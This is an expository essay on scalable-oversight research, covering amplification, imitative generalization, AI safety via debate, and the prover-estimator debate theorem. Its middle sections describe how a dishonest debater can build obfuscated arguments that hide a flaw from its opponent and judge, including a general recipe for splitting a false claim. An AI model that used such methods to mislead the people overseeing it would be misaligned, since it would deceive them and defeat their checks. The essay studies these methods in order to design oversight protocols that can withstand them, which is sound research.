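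The averaging would be fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 500 sentences is 2 percent more likely under "great success" than under "minor success". Together they favor "great success" by 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000 to 1. A language model could pick up a pattern like that in training. But if the assistants' estimates were all 2 percent too high, they would produce the same ratio from sentences that favored neither meaning.

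Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* that translation sometimes works without parallel texts. Christiano found the existing methods impressive but did not think they solved his problem. As far as he knew, they could not give a user confidence estimates or explain an expression with no English equivalent. He saw no reason to think they used everything the model understood. They also apply only to translation, whereas he expected the same difficulty wherever a model's intuitions are supported only by a good fit to data. For example, if a model predicts by intuition that a business plan will make money, its user has to decide whether to trust the prediction without being able to examine the reasons for it.

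### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised related doubts in 2018. He began with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. The person does not understand the conversation, whether or not the room as a whole does. Yudkowsky pictured amplification as a bureaucracy of such people, each working for one day on a fragment of a problem. If the bureaucracy comes to understand something that none of its members do, their good intentions do not control how it uses that understanding. The argument therefore needs a premise beyond the good intentions of the parts, and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano wanted.

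Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole, but argued that misalignment comes from particular pressures in a system, such as a search for whatever earns approval. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search of this kind, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

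Yudkowsky asked how any number of assistants who start the day knowing arithmetic, and have only until evening to learn algebra, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough to someone without calculus. The assistants might produce it by following a program that none of them understood, but then none of them could tell whether it was being put to good use. Christiano said the obvious way to persuade Yudkowsky would be to run the experiment, although inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected systems built this way to do things that looked even harder to him.

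Another of Yudkowsky's objections comes close to Christiano's later counterexample. He argued that someone who can reason aloud about the board game Go but cannot learn from playing it lacks part of what makes people intelligent. An overseer who checks reasoning step by step would have to check a step such as "develop a feel for Go by playing Go", and a written explanation leaves out most of what happens in that step. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could inspect such steps and tell whether they would add up to a safe and intelligent system would already know how to build one directly. Christiano agreed that a safe way to combine agents could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, though this would take vast resources. He saw this as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard.

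They also disagreed about what happens when the model copies its team imperfectly. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but Yudkowsky doubted that an approximate copy would be. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and secretly sends phone signals. Testing shows that it solves the cube but not that it does nothing else. Christiano did not expect perfect copies. He wanted the amplified team, which should be more capable than the model in training, to examine that model's reasoning for harmful side effects. He also wanted separate methods for finding the inputs on which the model would behave worst. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He hoped that imperfect copying would make a model less competent without making it dangerous, which is a more precise version of the assumption about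 errors.

*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, which examines Christiano's related proposal ALBA, grants that amplification might plausibly work. It objects that a researcher can't do much with this, because people who find something plausible rarely have a model detailed enough to prove it. Christiano answered that he was aiming for an argument from "plausible empirical assumptions plus very good evidence for those assumptions."

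### What the toy tasks tested

The five toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used mostly test whether errors accumulate. Their hand-written program specified how to split each task, so the overseer had a decomposition before training began. The researchers also chose tasks whose parts were easy to separate. For instance, the program split the task of finding the label attached to a group of connected points into finding a point on the way to the label and then finding the label from that point.

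For the task with repeated shuffles, they tracked accuracy by the number of times a question had to be split. The team soon answered almost every question about two or three shuffles, which it could do without the model's help. At each further level, the team was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because a correct answer depended on several others being correct. The model was also less accurate than the team it was copying. These losses were small enough that the model still learned to handle up to 63 shuffles.

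The setup limited the spread of errors. A lookup that was always correct answered the questions at the bottom of the tree, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. When the model's answers contradicted one another, the program could return a question mark instead of guessing. The model moved to larger problems only after it could predict at least 85 percent of the team's answers.

In the task of finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, the splitting itself corrected mistakes. The program asked the model for the first step of the route, then got a second suggestion, either by asking again or by picking a neighboring point at random. It discarded any suggestion that was not next to the starting point, and if both remained, it asked about distances and kept the closer one. This lets a model improve on its earlier answers, but it requires an easy way to compare two answers,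 and there is none in the dispute about "qapla".

The results leave the other assumptions largely untested. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, so they let the trained model find its own way to the team's answers. For long documents, they suggest letting the overseer look at small parts as needed, in the hope that questions will eventually depend on single facts.

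### Restricting the claim or repairing the scheme

Lemma-incorporation turns the four assumptions into conditions:

*If an overseer can find easier subquestions that settle a question, assistants can answer them separately, and the errors stay small when the answers are combined, then amplification can train a model to answer that question, provided the model can learn what the team does.*

None of the counterexamples contradicts this version. It covers the repeated shuffles and the count of function calls, if the assistants are accurate enough. It excludes the engineer's hunch and the meaning of "qapla". But the excluded questions may be among the most important to a developer, because a system trained directly on data can act on knowledge that amplification cannot reach. Christiano therefore looked for a way to change the scheme.

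In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes explains the result, which came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI. Imitative generalization searches only through descriptions that people can understand, so nobody has to split the search into parts.

Her example is a set of labeled dog photos in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A second set has no labels, and some of its huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", since that rule fits the first set perfectly. Imitative generalization instead looks for written instructions z with the highest score:

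log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the data. The sum measures how well a person following the instructions would predict the label of each labeled photo. People can't reliably put numbers on either of these, so they compare pairs of options, and models learn to imitate their judgments. People then use the winning instructions to label photos from the second set, and a final model learns from those labels. Each model only has to imitate people on the kind of example it trained on, which avoids the change in distribution that causes errors in reward models.

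Suppose people find "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. The fluffy-dog rule then starts with a lead of about 6.9 in the score, using natural logarithms, and wins if both rules predict the labels equally well. But if the pixel rule gives the correct labels an average probability of 95 percent and the fluffy-dog rule only 90 percent, each photo reduces the lead by about 0.054. Some of the lead remains after 100 photos, but it is gone after 128. People's sense of plausibility therefore protects them only while the sensible description predicts about as well as its rivals.

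In the Klingon case, a helper model would explain phrases to a person who tries to predict the next word. Training would improve the helper until her predictions were good, and she could then use its explanations to judge translations. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that if the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could simply give her the word, or mention a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. She would then predict correctly without learning anything about the sentence. The scheme needs judgments of plausibility to rule out such explanations, and Christiano wrote that nobody had a credible way to represent those judgments for complicated programs. He thought a crude rule might be enough for translation, namely that a helper should mostly explain what words mean.

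The assumptions about decomposition also come up when everything a large network knows is written out as instructions. These would be far too long to read, so Barnes suggests using amplification or debate to help people find the parts they need. Judging whether the whole description is plausible is harder to divide up, because its parts may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

Barnes considers replacing the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts do, so people wouldn't have to put every detail into words. For example, someone might note that a certain unit detects dogs' ears. The notes could be wrong, since calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the first set of photos just as well. A person might catch that mistake by noticing that the supposed husky detector ignores ears, tails and fur. It is much less clear what to look for in a network that predicts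 how proteins fold.

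## How obfuscated arguments undermined the first case for debate

In amplification, an overseer who wants a good answer chooses the subquestions, but in debate the competing systems choose them, and one may be defending a false answer. The 2018 argument for debate assumes that the opponent of such a system can find the false step and challenge it. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested the argument with people as both debaters and judges.

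### Debates about physics

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Two people who understood the problem debated it before a judge who didn't. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one by whatever means worked. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, because they thought a small improvement over a baseline would not show that honesty had a systematic advantage.

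The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they were unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers therefore made each debater set out a few claims and object to the other's claims. Each new round dealt with one disputed objection, and the last round decided the debate.

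Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced need not rise. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more. When a step was challenged, the debater used whichever meaning supported it.

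The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. A debater can question copies of the opponent saved when it made an earlier statement, which don't know how the debate has gone since. If the copies answer consistently, their answer settles what the statement meant and exposes the false step. If they contradict each other, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

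Debaters also gave probabilities, and awarding the win to whoever was closer to the truth could reward overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater then wins 98 percent of the time. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano replaced this rule with a score based on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

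These changes repaired the rules of debate without adding any assumption about the questions or the debaters.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes ran into a harder problem while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could point to one.

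She could have asked the judge to compare it with the argument about perpetual motion. But debate is supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments, since they may not understand either.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose. An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know to be flawed although neither can locate the flaw. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, cites a test that identifies composite numbers without finding their factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X and makes two claims:

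1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. If she could always tell, she could factor the number by asking about different values of X, since about a thousand answers would identify the smaller prime. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, saying that her proof must contain a mistake he can't find. The judge can check individual steps of these long arguments, but the honest proof will pass every check and the dishonest one will pass almost every check.

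Barnes and Christiano do not believe this particular example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that there is none.

The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including the one about the iceberg. The honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine them. In one, the debaters had reached around 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. The debaters' probabilities for each claim differed by at most about 4 percentage points, so a judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent confident to side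 with the honest debater.

### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true and argues for both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false because F is false. If A is false, "if A, then F" counts as true, since in formal logic an "if" statement with a false first half is always true.

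He can split each of these in the same way. To defend A, he picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if that first claim is true, then A". After two rounds of splitting there are four statements, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one is false. The method works best if the debater doesn't know which one it is, because an opponent with the same knowledge won't know either.

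It is less clear that the recipe works for every claim in ordinary language. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said it was plausible that the recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know.

Suppose a debate has three rounds, and each round splits the disputed claim into ten subclaims. The full argument then has 1,000 final steps, or leaves. One leaf is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. She has to guess which subclaim to dispute in each round, so her chance of reaching the false leaf is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. After 693 debates, her chance of having found it at least once is still only about 50 percent. A fourth round would reduce her chance in each debate to 1 in 10,000.

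A heavier penalty for getting caught would not help much if judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in 100 but always recognizes the false one. An honest argument of this size would lose about 10 debates in 1,000, and the flawed argument about 11. Any penalty large enough to deter the dishonest debater would punish an honest one almost as often.

### The guilty lemma

The second step of the case for debate fails here because knowing that an argument is flawed is easier than finding the flaw. The guilty lemma is that a debater who knows an argument is flawed can find the flaw.

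The prime-counting debate relied on this lemma because Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was false. With 300-digit numbers, no realistic Bob could know that. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar case in which the debaters can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate in longer ones. Suppose Alice's total is 8 too high and she spreads the excess evenly, so that each half appears about 4 too high, each quarter 2 and each eighth 1. After that, ignoring errors in the estimates, each split leaves the extra prime in only one half, and Bob has to guess which. If he needs ten more halvings to reach a range he can count, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her.

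Irving and colleagues gave the debaters in their theorem unlimited computing power, which hid the lemma. A debater with unlimited computing power can try every reply and will find a winning one if it exists, so the proof only required a good objection to exist and did not have to cover the search for it. In one of their examples, a debater disputing a proof thousands of pages long can name the lemma and page where the proof first goes wrong. Their main worry there was whether the judge could follow the dispute, although they also asked whether a debater might slip in a hidden flaw that its opponent failed to point out.

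Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that trained models would learn to represent huge arguments compactly and unpack whichever part the judge needed to see. They came to consider this too optimistic. They credited Irving and others with raising the general difficulty years earlier, and added that people could often construct examples of it in ordinary language that looked much like honest arguments.

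Stated as a condition, the lemma gives a narrower claim:

*If an honest debater can locate the flaw in any false argument with the computing power it has, then honesty is the best strategy in a debate before a judge who judges the final step correctly.*

### What limited debaters can settle

Cross-examination extends the problems that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

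MA is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers can be checked by a randomized polynomial-time algorithm, given a proof of polynomial length. If the answer is yes, the algorithm accepts some proof more than two-thirds of the time, and if the answer is no, it accepts any given proof less than a third of the time. MA includes NP but is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE.

The reason for the drop is that debate is unnecessary when an argument is short enough for a debater to search completely, and when the argument is too long to search, the honest debater may miss its flaw. The debaters could write out a short argument in full and have a model trained to imitate a human check every step.

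Barnes and Christiano make an exception for arguments that remain correct unless many steps are false. If it took 100 false steps out of 1,000 to overturn an argument, a debater who guessed at random would pick a false step in one out of every ten debates.

They found the restriction serious in practice. Like the senior engineer with her hunch about the code, experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they can't write out an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check step by step.

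### Completeness and soundness

Debate loses either soundness or completeness, depending on how the judge treats arguments that might be obfuscated. Under the rule used in the physics debates, the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent finds no flaw. That includes obfuscated arguments, so the debate is unsound. Rejecting every argument that could contain a hidden flaw restores soundness, but completeness fails because the judge also rejects long arguments that are honest and correct.

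In her 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. She said she had never claimed that soundness was impossible to achieve, since judges can ignore any argument that looks as if it might be obfuscated. The difficulty is avoiding also ignoring honest arguments that look similar.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if an argument had one. In the RSA example, they would know where to look in the proof that the test works, because their mathematical concepts let them quickly recognize a false lemma, but they would not know where to look among the claims about factors. Such a protocol could accept the first argument and reject the second, even if both were too long to check in full.

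### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, made sure that the honest debater can find the flaw by requiring the other debater to write out the whole argument. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. Debater A writes a complete transcript of the reasoning, in steps that a person could judge.
2. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong.
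3. The judge checks only that step. If it is correct, A's answer stands. Otherwise B wins.

In the example with 1,000 leaves, B would read all 1,000 and identify the false one, and the judge would still read only one. The scheme is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the work of doing the task. The number of human judgments does not depend on T. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that are efficient in the same two ways but use a single system with no opponent.

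Debate can split an argument into halves and still work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which A states what the computation looks like at its midpoint, B picks a half to dispute, and they continue until one step is left. This works because the honest debater can run the whole computation and so knows what the midpoint should be.

Human judgments vary, so the paper also covers steps whose answers are uncertain. Suppose A is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude any study with a clear flaw in its methods. A predicts that three-quarters of raters would find such a flaw in one study. If B disputes this, the judge asks a number of raters and checks whether the proportion who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

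If B does not object, the debaters draw the answer at random using A's probability. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the answer, so neither can control it. This deals with a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of each event so that every one looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

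The random version needs a new condition because many tiny errors in the probabilities could add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if no probability is off by more than δ, the chance of a yes at the end is off by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K². If K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A constant number of judgments can therefore still be very large, although the constants did not have to be small for the proof to work.

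### The cost of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate applies only when there is a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough for a model to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this requirement as a key limitation, and in their later paper on prover-estimator debate they call it a significant sacrifice. For the code change, the writer would have to document how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

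The condition comes from the proof, but it may be stricter than necessary. Debaters may be able to find any flaw in an argument far too long to write out, as Barnes thought they could with the proof about the primality test.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains why length matters. A model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to check the solution. Even if the person's check is only polynomially longer than the model's solution, it can be too long to use. If the check's length is the cube of the solution's, a person would need a billion steps to check a 1,000-step solution.

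Bringing back some recursion is an obvious remedy, but it lets A make claims that neither debater can evaluate. A would write 1,000 steps in the model's own terms, then expand only the step that B disputes into 1,000 steps that people can check. This takes 2,000 steps, while a full expansion would take a million. But in the first 1,000 steps, A could divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claim that each contains no factor. At most two of those claims are false, and B doesn't know which to have A expand.

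The post suggests letting B test whether A can answer such questions. B chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of A whether various ranges contain a factor of the product. Since B knows the primes, it can catch a false answer. But a reader pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against A only if the new problem was known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form.

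The test also requires B to create a problem together with its solution. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs unpredictably, creating a suitable problem with a known solution is too hard. Prover-estimator debate, published a year later, avoids this difficulty because the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true.

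## The stability condition added to debate, and its correction

An honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require her to point to a flaw she can't find. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in June 2025, drops that requirement. One system, the prover (Alice in the paper), makes an argument and splits it into parts. The other, the estimator (Bob), only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

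Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that code reviewers struggle to spot bugs by reading, but can often tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts.

### How the protocol works

Suppose the question is whether a code change is free of bugs.

1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
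2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, such as one for each of ten parts of the change.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. His estimates can depend on one another, so he can say, for example, that exactly one of the ten is false.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim. Alice splits it, and Bob estimates again. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she named and loses when it is in the other direction.
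6. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates in the comparison.

Alice can challenge Bob's estimate for the original claim in the same way. Bob loses whatever she gains. For example, if he gives a claim 60 percent and she says "too low", she gains 0.3 times the value of the round if his next estimates imply 90 percent, and loses 0.1 times that value if they imply 50 percent. If she says "about right", neither gains anything.

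Each round is worth more than the one before it. Suppose the change is free of bugs, but Bob gives this only a 40 percent chance. Alice says "too low". Bob can then give estimates that imply 10 percent, which is even further from the truth, and Alice loses 0.3 times the value of the round. But he can't do this in every round, because a person judges the last claim. If the rounds are worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, Alice can lose at most 111 points in the first three, while she gains 250 by catching an error of 25 percentage points in the fourth.

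### Why Bob can survive a flaw that nobody can find

Now suppose both systems know from a failing test that exactly one of the change's ten parts contains a bug, but neither knows which one. Alice claims that the change has no bugs. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have had to choose one part to dispute, and he would have been right one time in ten.

Under the new rules, Bob gives the main claim a 0 percent chance and says that exactly one part has a bug, so each part has a 90 percent chance of being fine. These estimates are consistent with each other. If Alice picks a part and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She gets no opening reward, because Bob's 0 percent guarantees that the draw will go against her. She would have done better to admit that the change had a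 bug.

Alice might know a little more, for instance that five of the ten parts have tests thorough enough to rule out a bug. If Bob still gave every part 90 percent, she could pick one of those five, say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. Bob should give those five parts 100 percent and the other five 80 percent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice can bet against his probabilities and profit on average, they shift the probabilities to reduce that profit, then look for another profitable bet. This method is online gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits the number of shifts. The finished Bob consists of those shifts, each of which uses only computations that Alice could do herself, so he doesn't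 need to be much more powerful than she is.

Nobody could build Bob this way in practice, since each shift requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training has to find him. He also has to suit Alice's particular strategy. This is a leader-follower game, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob makes the best reply to it. Its solution is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Guan and Hou tried training language models on the protocol in *When Debate Fails*.

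### Provability, stability and the two guarantees

The same rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little, so her argument has to meet two conditions.

The paper calls the first A-provability, where A is the set of strategies available to Alice. Provability means that one of those strategies correctly answers every subclaim in her argument, down to the ones that people judge. An honest Alice who can't answer a subclaim can't tell whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If her case for a code change depends on how a server will behave under a load she knows nothing about, Bob can give that subclaim a probability of 50 percent and she can't correct him.

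The second condition is stability. In the version of July 2026, it amounts to this:

*An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability that his estimates imply for the main claim is within ρε of the truth.*

The truth here is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Bob's probability for a subclaim is its marginal probability, which is its chance of being true averaged over the possible truth values of the other subclaims. ρ (rho) limits how much his errors can grow from the subclaims to the main claim.

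The main theorem has two halves:

- *Completeness: if Alice's argument is provable and ρ-stable, she can guarantee herself a positive average payoff by being honest, however powerful Bob is.*
- *Soundness: whatever strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average payoff to little more than the opening reward for the questions she answers correctly.*

Only completeness requires provability and stability. If Alice defends a false answer with an unstable argument made of subclaims that nobody can evaluate, Bob can still stop her from gaining by it. When the conditions fail, the protocol may also reject a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments that rely on unstable splits. Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer, and training should teach her to choose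 it over any unstable ones she knows.

Soundness is a statement about averages, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in every debate. It also assumes that people judge the last claim correctly, which a bias they all share could prevent.

### A majority of studies and a chain of claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the conclusion depends on what most studies found, and ρ is 4. To see where such a value can come from, suppose that eight of twelve studies support the conclusion, which holds if more than six do. To make it fail, Bob has to cast doubt on at least two of the eight at once. If his probability for each study is within ε of the truth, he is wrong about at most 8ε of the eight on average. The chance that he is wrong about two or more is at most half of that, or 4ε.

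So if Bob wants to deny the conclusion altogether, he has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study. His best plan is to say that two of the eight studies, chosen at random, do not support the conclusion. This amounts to saying that each study has a 75 percent chance of supporting it. Alice can pick any of them, say "too low" and expect to gain 0.25 times the value of the round.

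An argument with twelve steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If all twelve are correct, Bob can still deny the conclusion by saying that exactly one step is false and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step an 11 in 12 chance of being true, so he is off by only about 8 percentage points on each one, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion. Here ρ is 12, equal to the number of subclaims, q.

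These errors can shrink further with each round. If every study's finding depends in turn on a majority of twelve checks, with the same margin, Bob must be wrong about some check by at least 1/16. In general, his largest error after d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ, and an honest Alice's advantage over a dishonest one shrinks roughly in proportion. For comparison, a debater who searches blindly for one false leaf in a tree with q branches at each level finds it once in qᵈ debates.

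| Rounds of splitting | Majority of twelve studies (4ᵈ) | Twelve steps that must all be correct (12ᵈ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 256 | 20,736 |

After four rounds, the stable argument gives Alice an advantage of about 1 in 256, while the chain of steps gives her about 1 in 20,736, which is no better than blind search. Because training relies on differences in payoff, it would need far more debates to favor honesty with the chain of steps.

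The value of ρ cannot exceed q, because the chance that at least one of q subclaims is wrong is at most q times the largest error. It can't be less than 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all. This is because Bob can put all his doubt into a single scenario with probability ε in which the conclusion fails, and no subclaim's probability is then off by more than ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people's judgments are imprecise, because one should distrust any argument that depends on the precise way many vague judgments combine. They compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. For a code change, Alice could provide enough overlapping tests that the argument for the change would still hold if any one of them were in doubt.

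Even a stable argument can require a lot of computation from Bob. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of true and false, and in the proof Bob has a probability for each one. The bound on his computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is about 164,000 for five subclaims, 11 billion for ten and 825 billion for twelve. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only in the sense that, for a fixed q, this factor doesn't grow as the questions get longer.

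The factor limits how much stability can help. With six studies, four of them in support, ρ is still 4 and the factor falls to about 1.6 million. But after four rounds the comparison is between 256 and 1,296, an improvement of about 5 times, compared with 81 times for twelve studies. The factor is an upper bound from the proof, and a trained Bob might need much less.

### The error in the 2025 preprint

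Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras submitted the first version of the paper on 16 June 2025. The version dated 23 July 2026 has three more authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun. According to a footnote in that version, the original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the three new authors found and fixed the error.

The 2025 definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities he gives subclaims once he knows the answers to the earlier ones. The new definition limits the errors in his marginal probabilities. The difference can be large. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least three of five pieces of evidence are sound. All five are sound, and Bob's probability for each may be off by 10 percentage points.

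If the limit applies to his conditional probabilities, he can't give any piece more than a 10 percent chance of being unsound, even after learning that others are unsound, so he can give the conclusion at most about a 0.9 percent chance of failing. If the limit applies only to his marginal probabilities, he can say there is a one in six chance that three of the five pieces, chosen at random, are unsound together. Each piece still has a 90 percent chance of being sound, but the conclusion has a 16.7 percent chance of failing.

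The footnote doesn't specify which half of the theorem was false. The code change with one hidden bug suggests it was soundness, though this is a reconstruction. In the 2025 protocol, random draws settled each subclaim in turn, using Bob's conditional probabilities. Alice chose a subclaim after seeing the draws, and Bob had to defend the conditional probability he had given it.

Bob believes that exactly one of the ten parts has a bug. In one debate in ten, the first nine parts all come out fine in the draws, so he has to give the tenth a 0 percent chance of being fine. But the draws only simulate his beliefs, and the tenth part is in fact fine nine times in ten. Alice picks it, says "too low" and gains 0.9 on average. In the other nine debates she can say "about right" and lose nothing.

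Bob could avoid this by giving every part 90 percent whatever the draws were. But ten independent chances of 90 percent imply a 35 percent chance that the whole change is free of bugs. Bob has already put that chance at 0, so Alice would win on the inconsistency. Either way, she benefits from defending a false claim whose flaw she can't find.

If Bob has to defend only his marginal probability, which is 90 percent for every part, Alice no longer profits. But an honest Alice can then catch him only when a marginal probability is wrong, so small errors in these probabilities must not overturn her conclusion. The definition of stability therefore has to use marginal probabilities too.

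| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stability limits | Conditional probabilities | Marginal probabilities |
| Value of ρ | ½ in the main theorem | 4 in the example of studies |
| Factor in Bob's computing cost | q × 2^(2q) | q × 2^(3q) |

With ρ at ½, errors in the subclaims had to shrink by half before reaching the main claim. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1, so no useful argument could meet that requirement. The corrected bound on Bob's cost is also higher, by a factor of about 1,000 for ten subclaims.

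In Lakatos's terms, stability was a condition added in response to obfuscated arguments, and it then needed repair itself. Something similar happened to the teacher's condition that every diagonal must divide its face, which the cylinder satisfied only because it has no diagonals. Both conditions concerned the right part of the proof but didn't state what the proof needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues said openly that the old theorem was false, as Lakatos recommended, and their new definition weakened the result but gave them a proof that works. The change therefore wasn't monster-barring, though it might look like it because they kept the word "stability" and changed its meaning.

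### Finding stable arguments

Completeness would be worthless if hardly any argument could meet the stability condition, so the 2025 preprint included a second theorem, according to which stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence. The preprint adapted a method that John von Neumann had used to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Wherever the original argument relied on one human judgment, the new argument would take a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for the same point. The number of pieces had to grow exponentially with the depth of the argument. If it tripled with each level, for example, four levels would need 81 pieces of evidence for every judgment.

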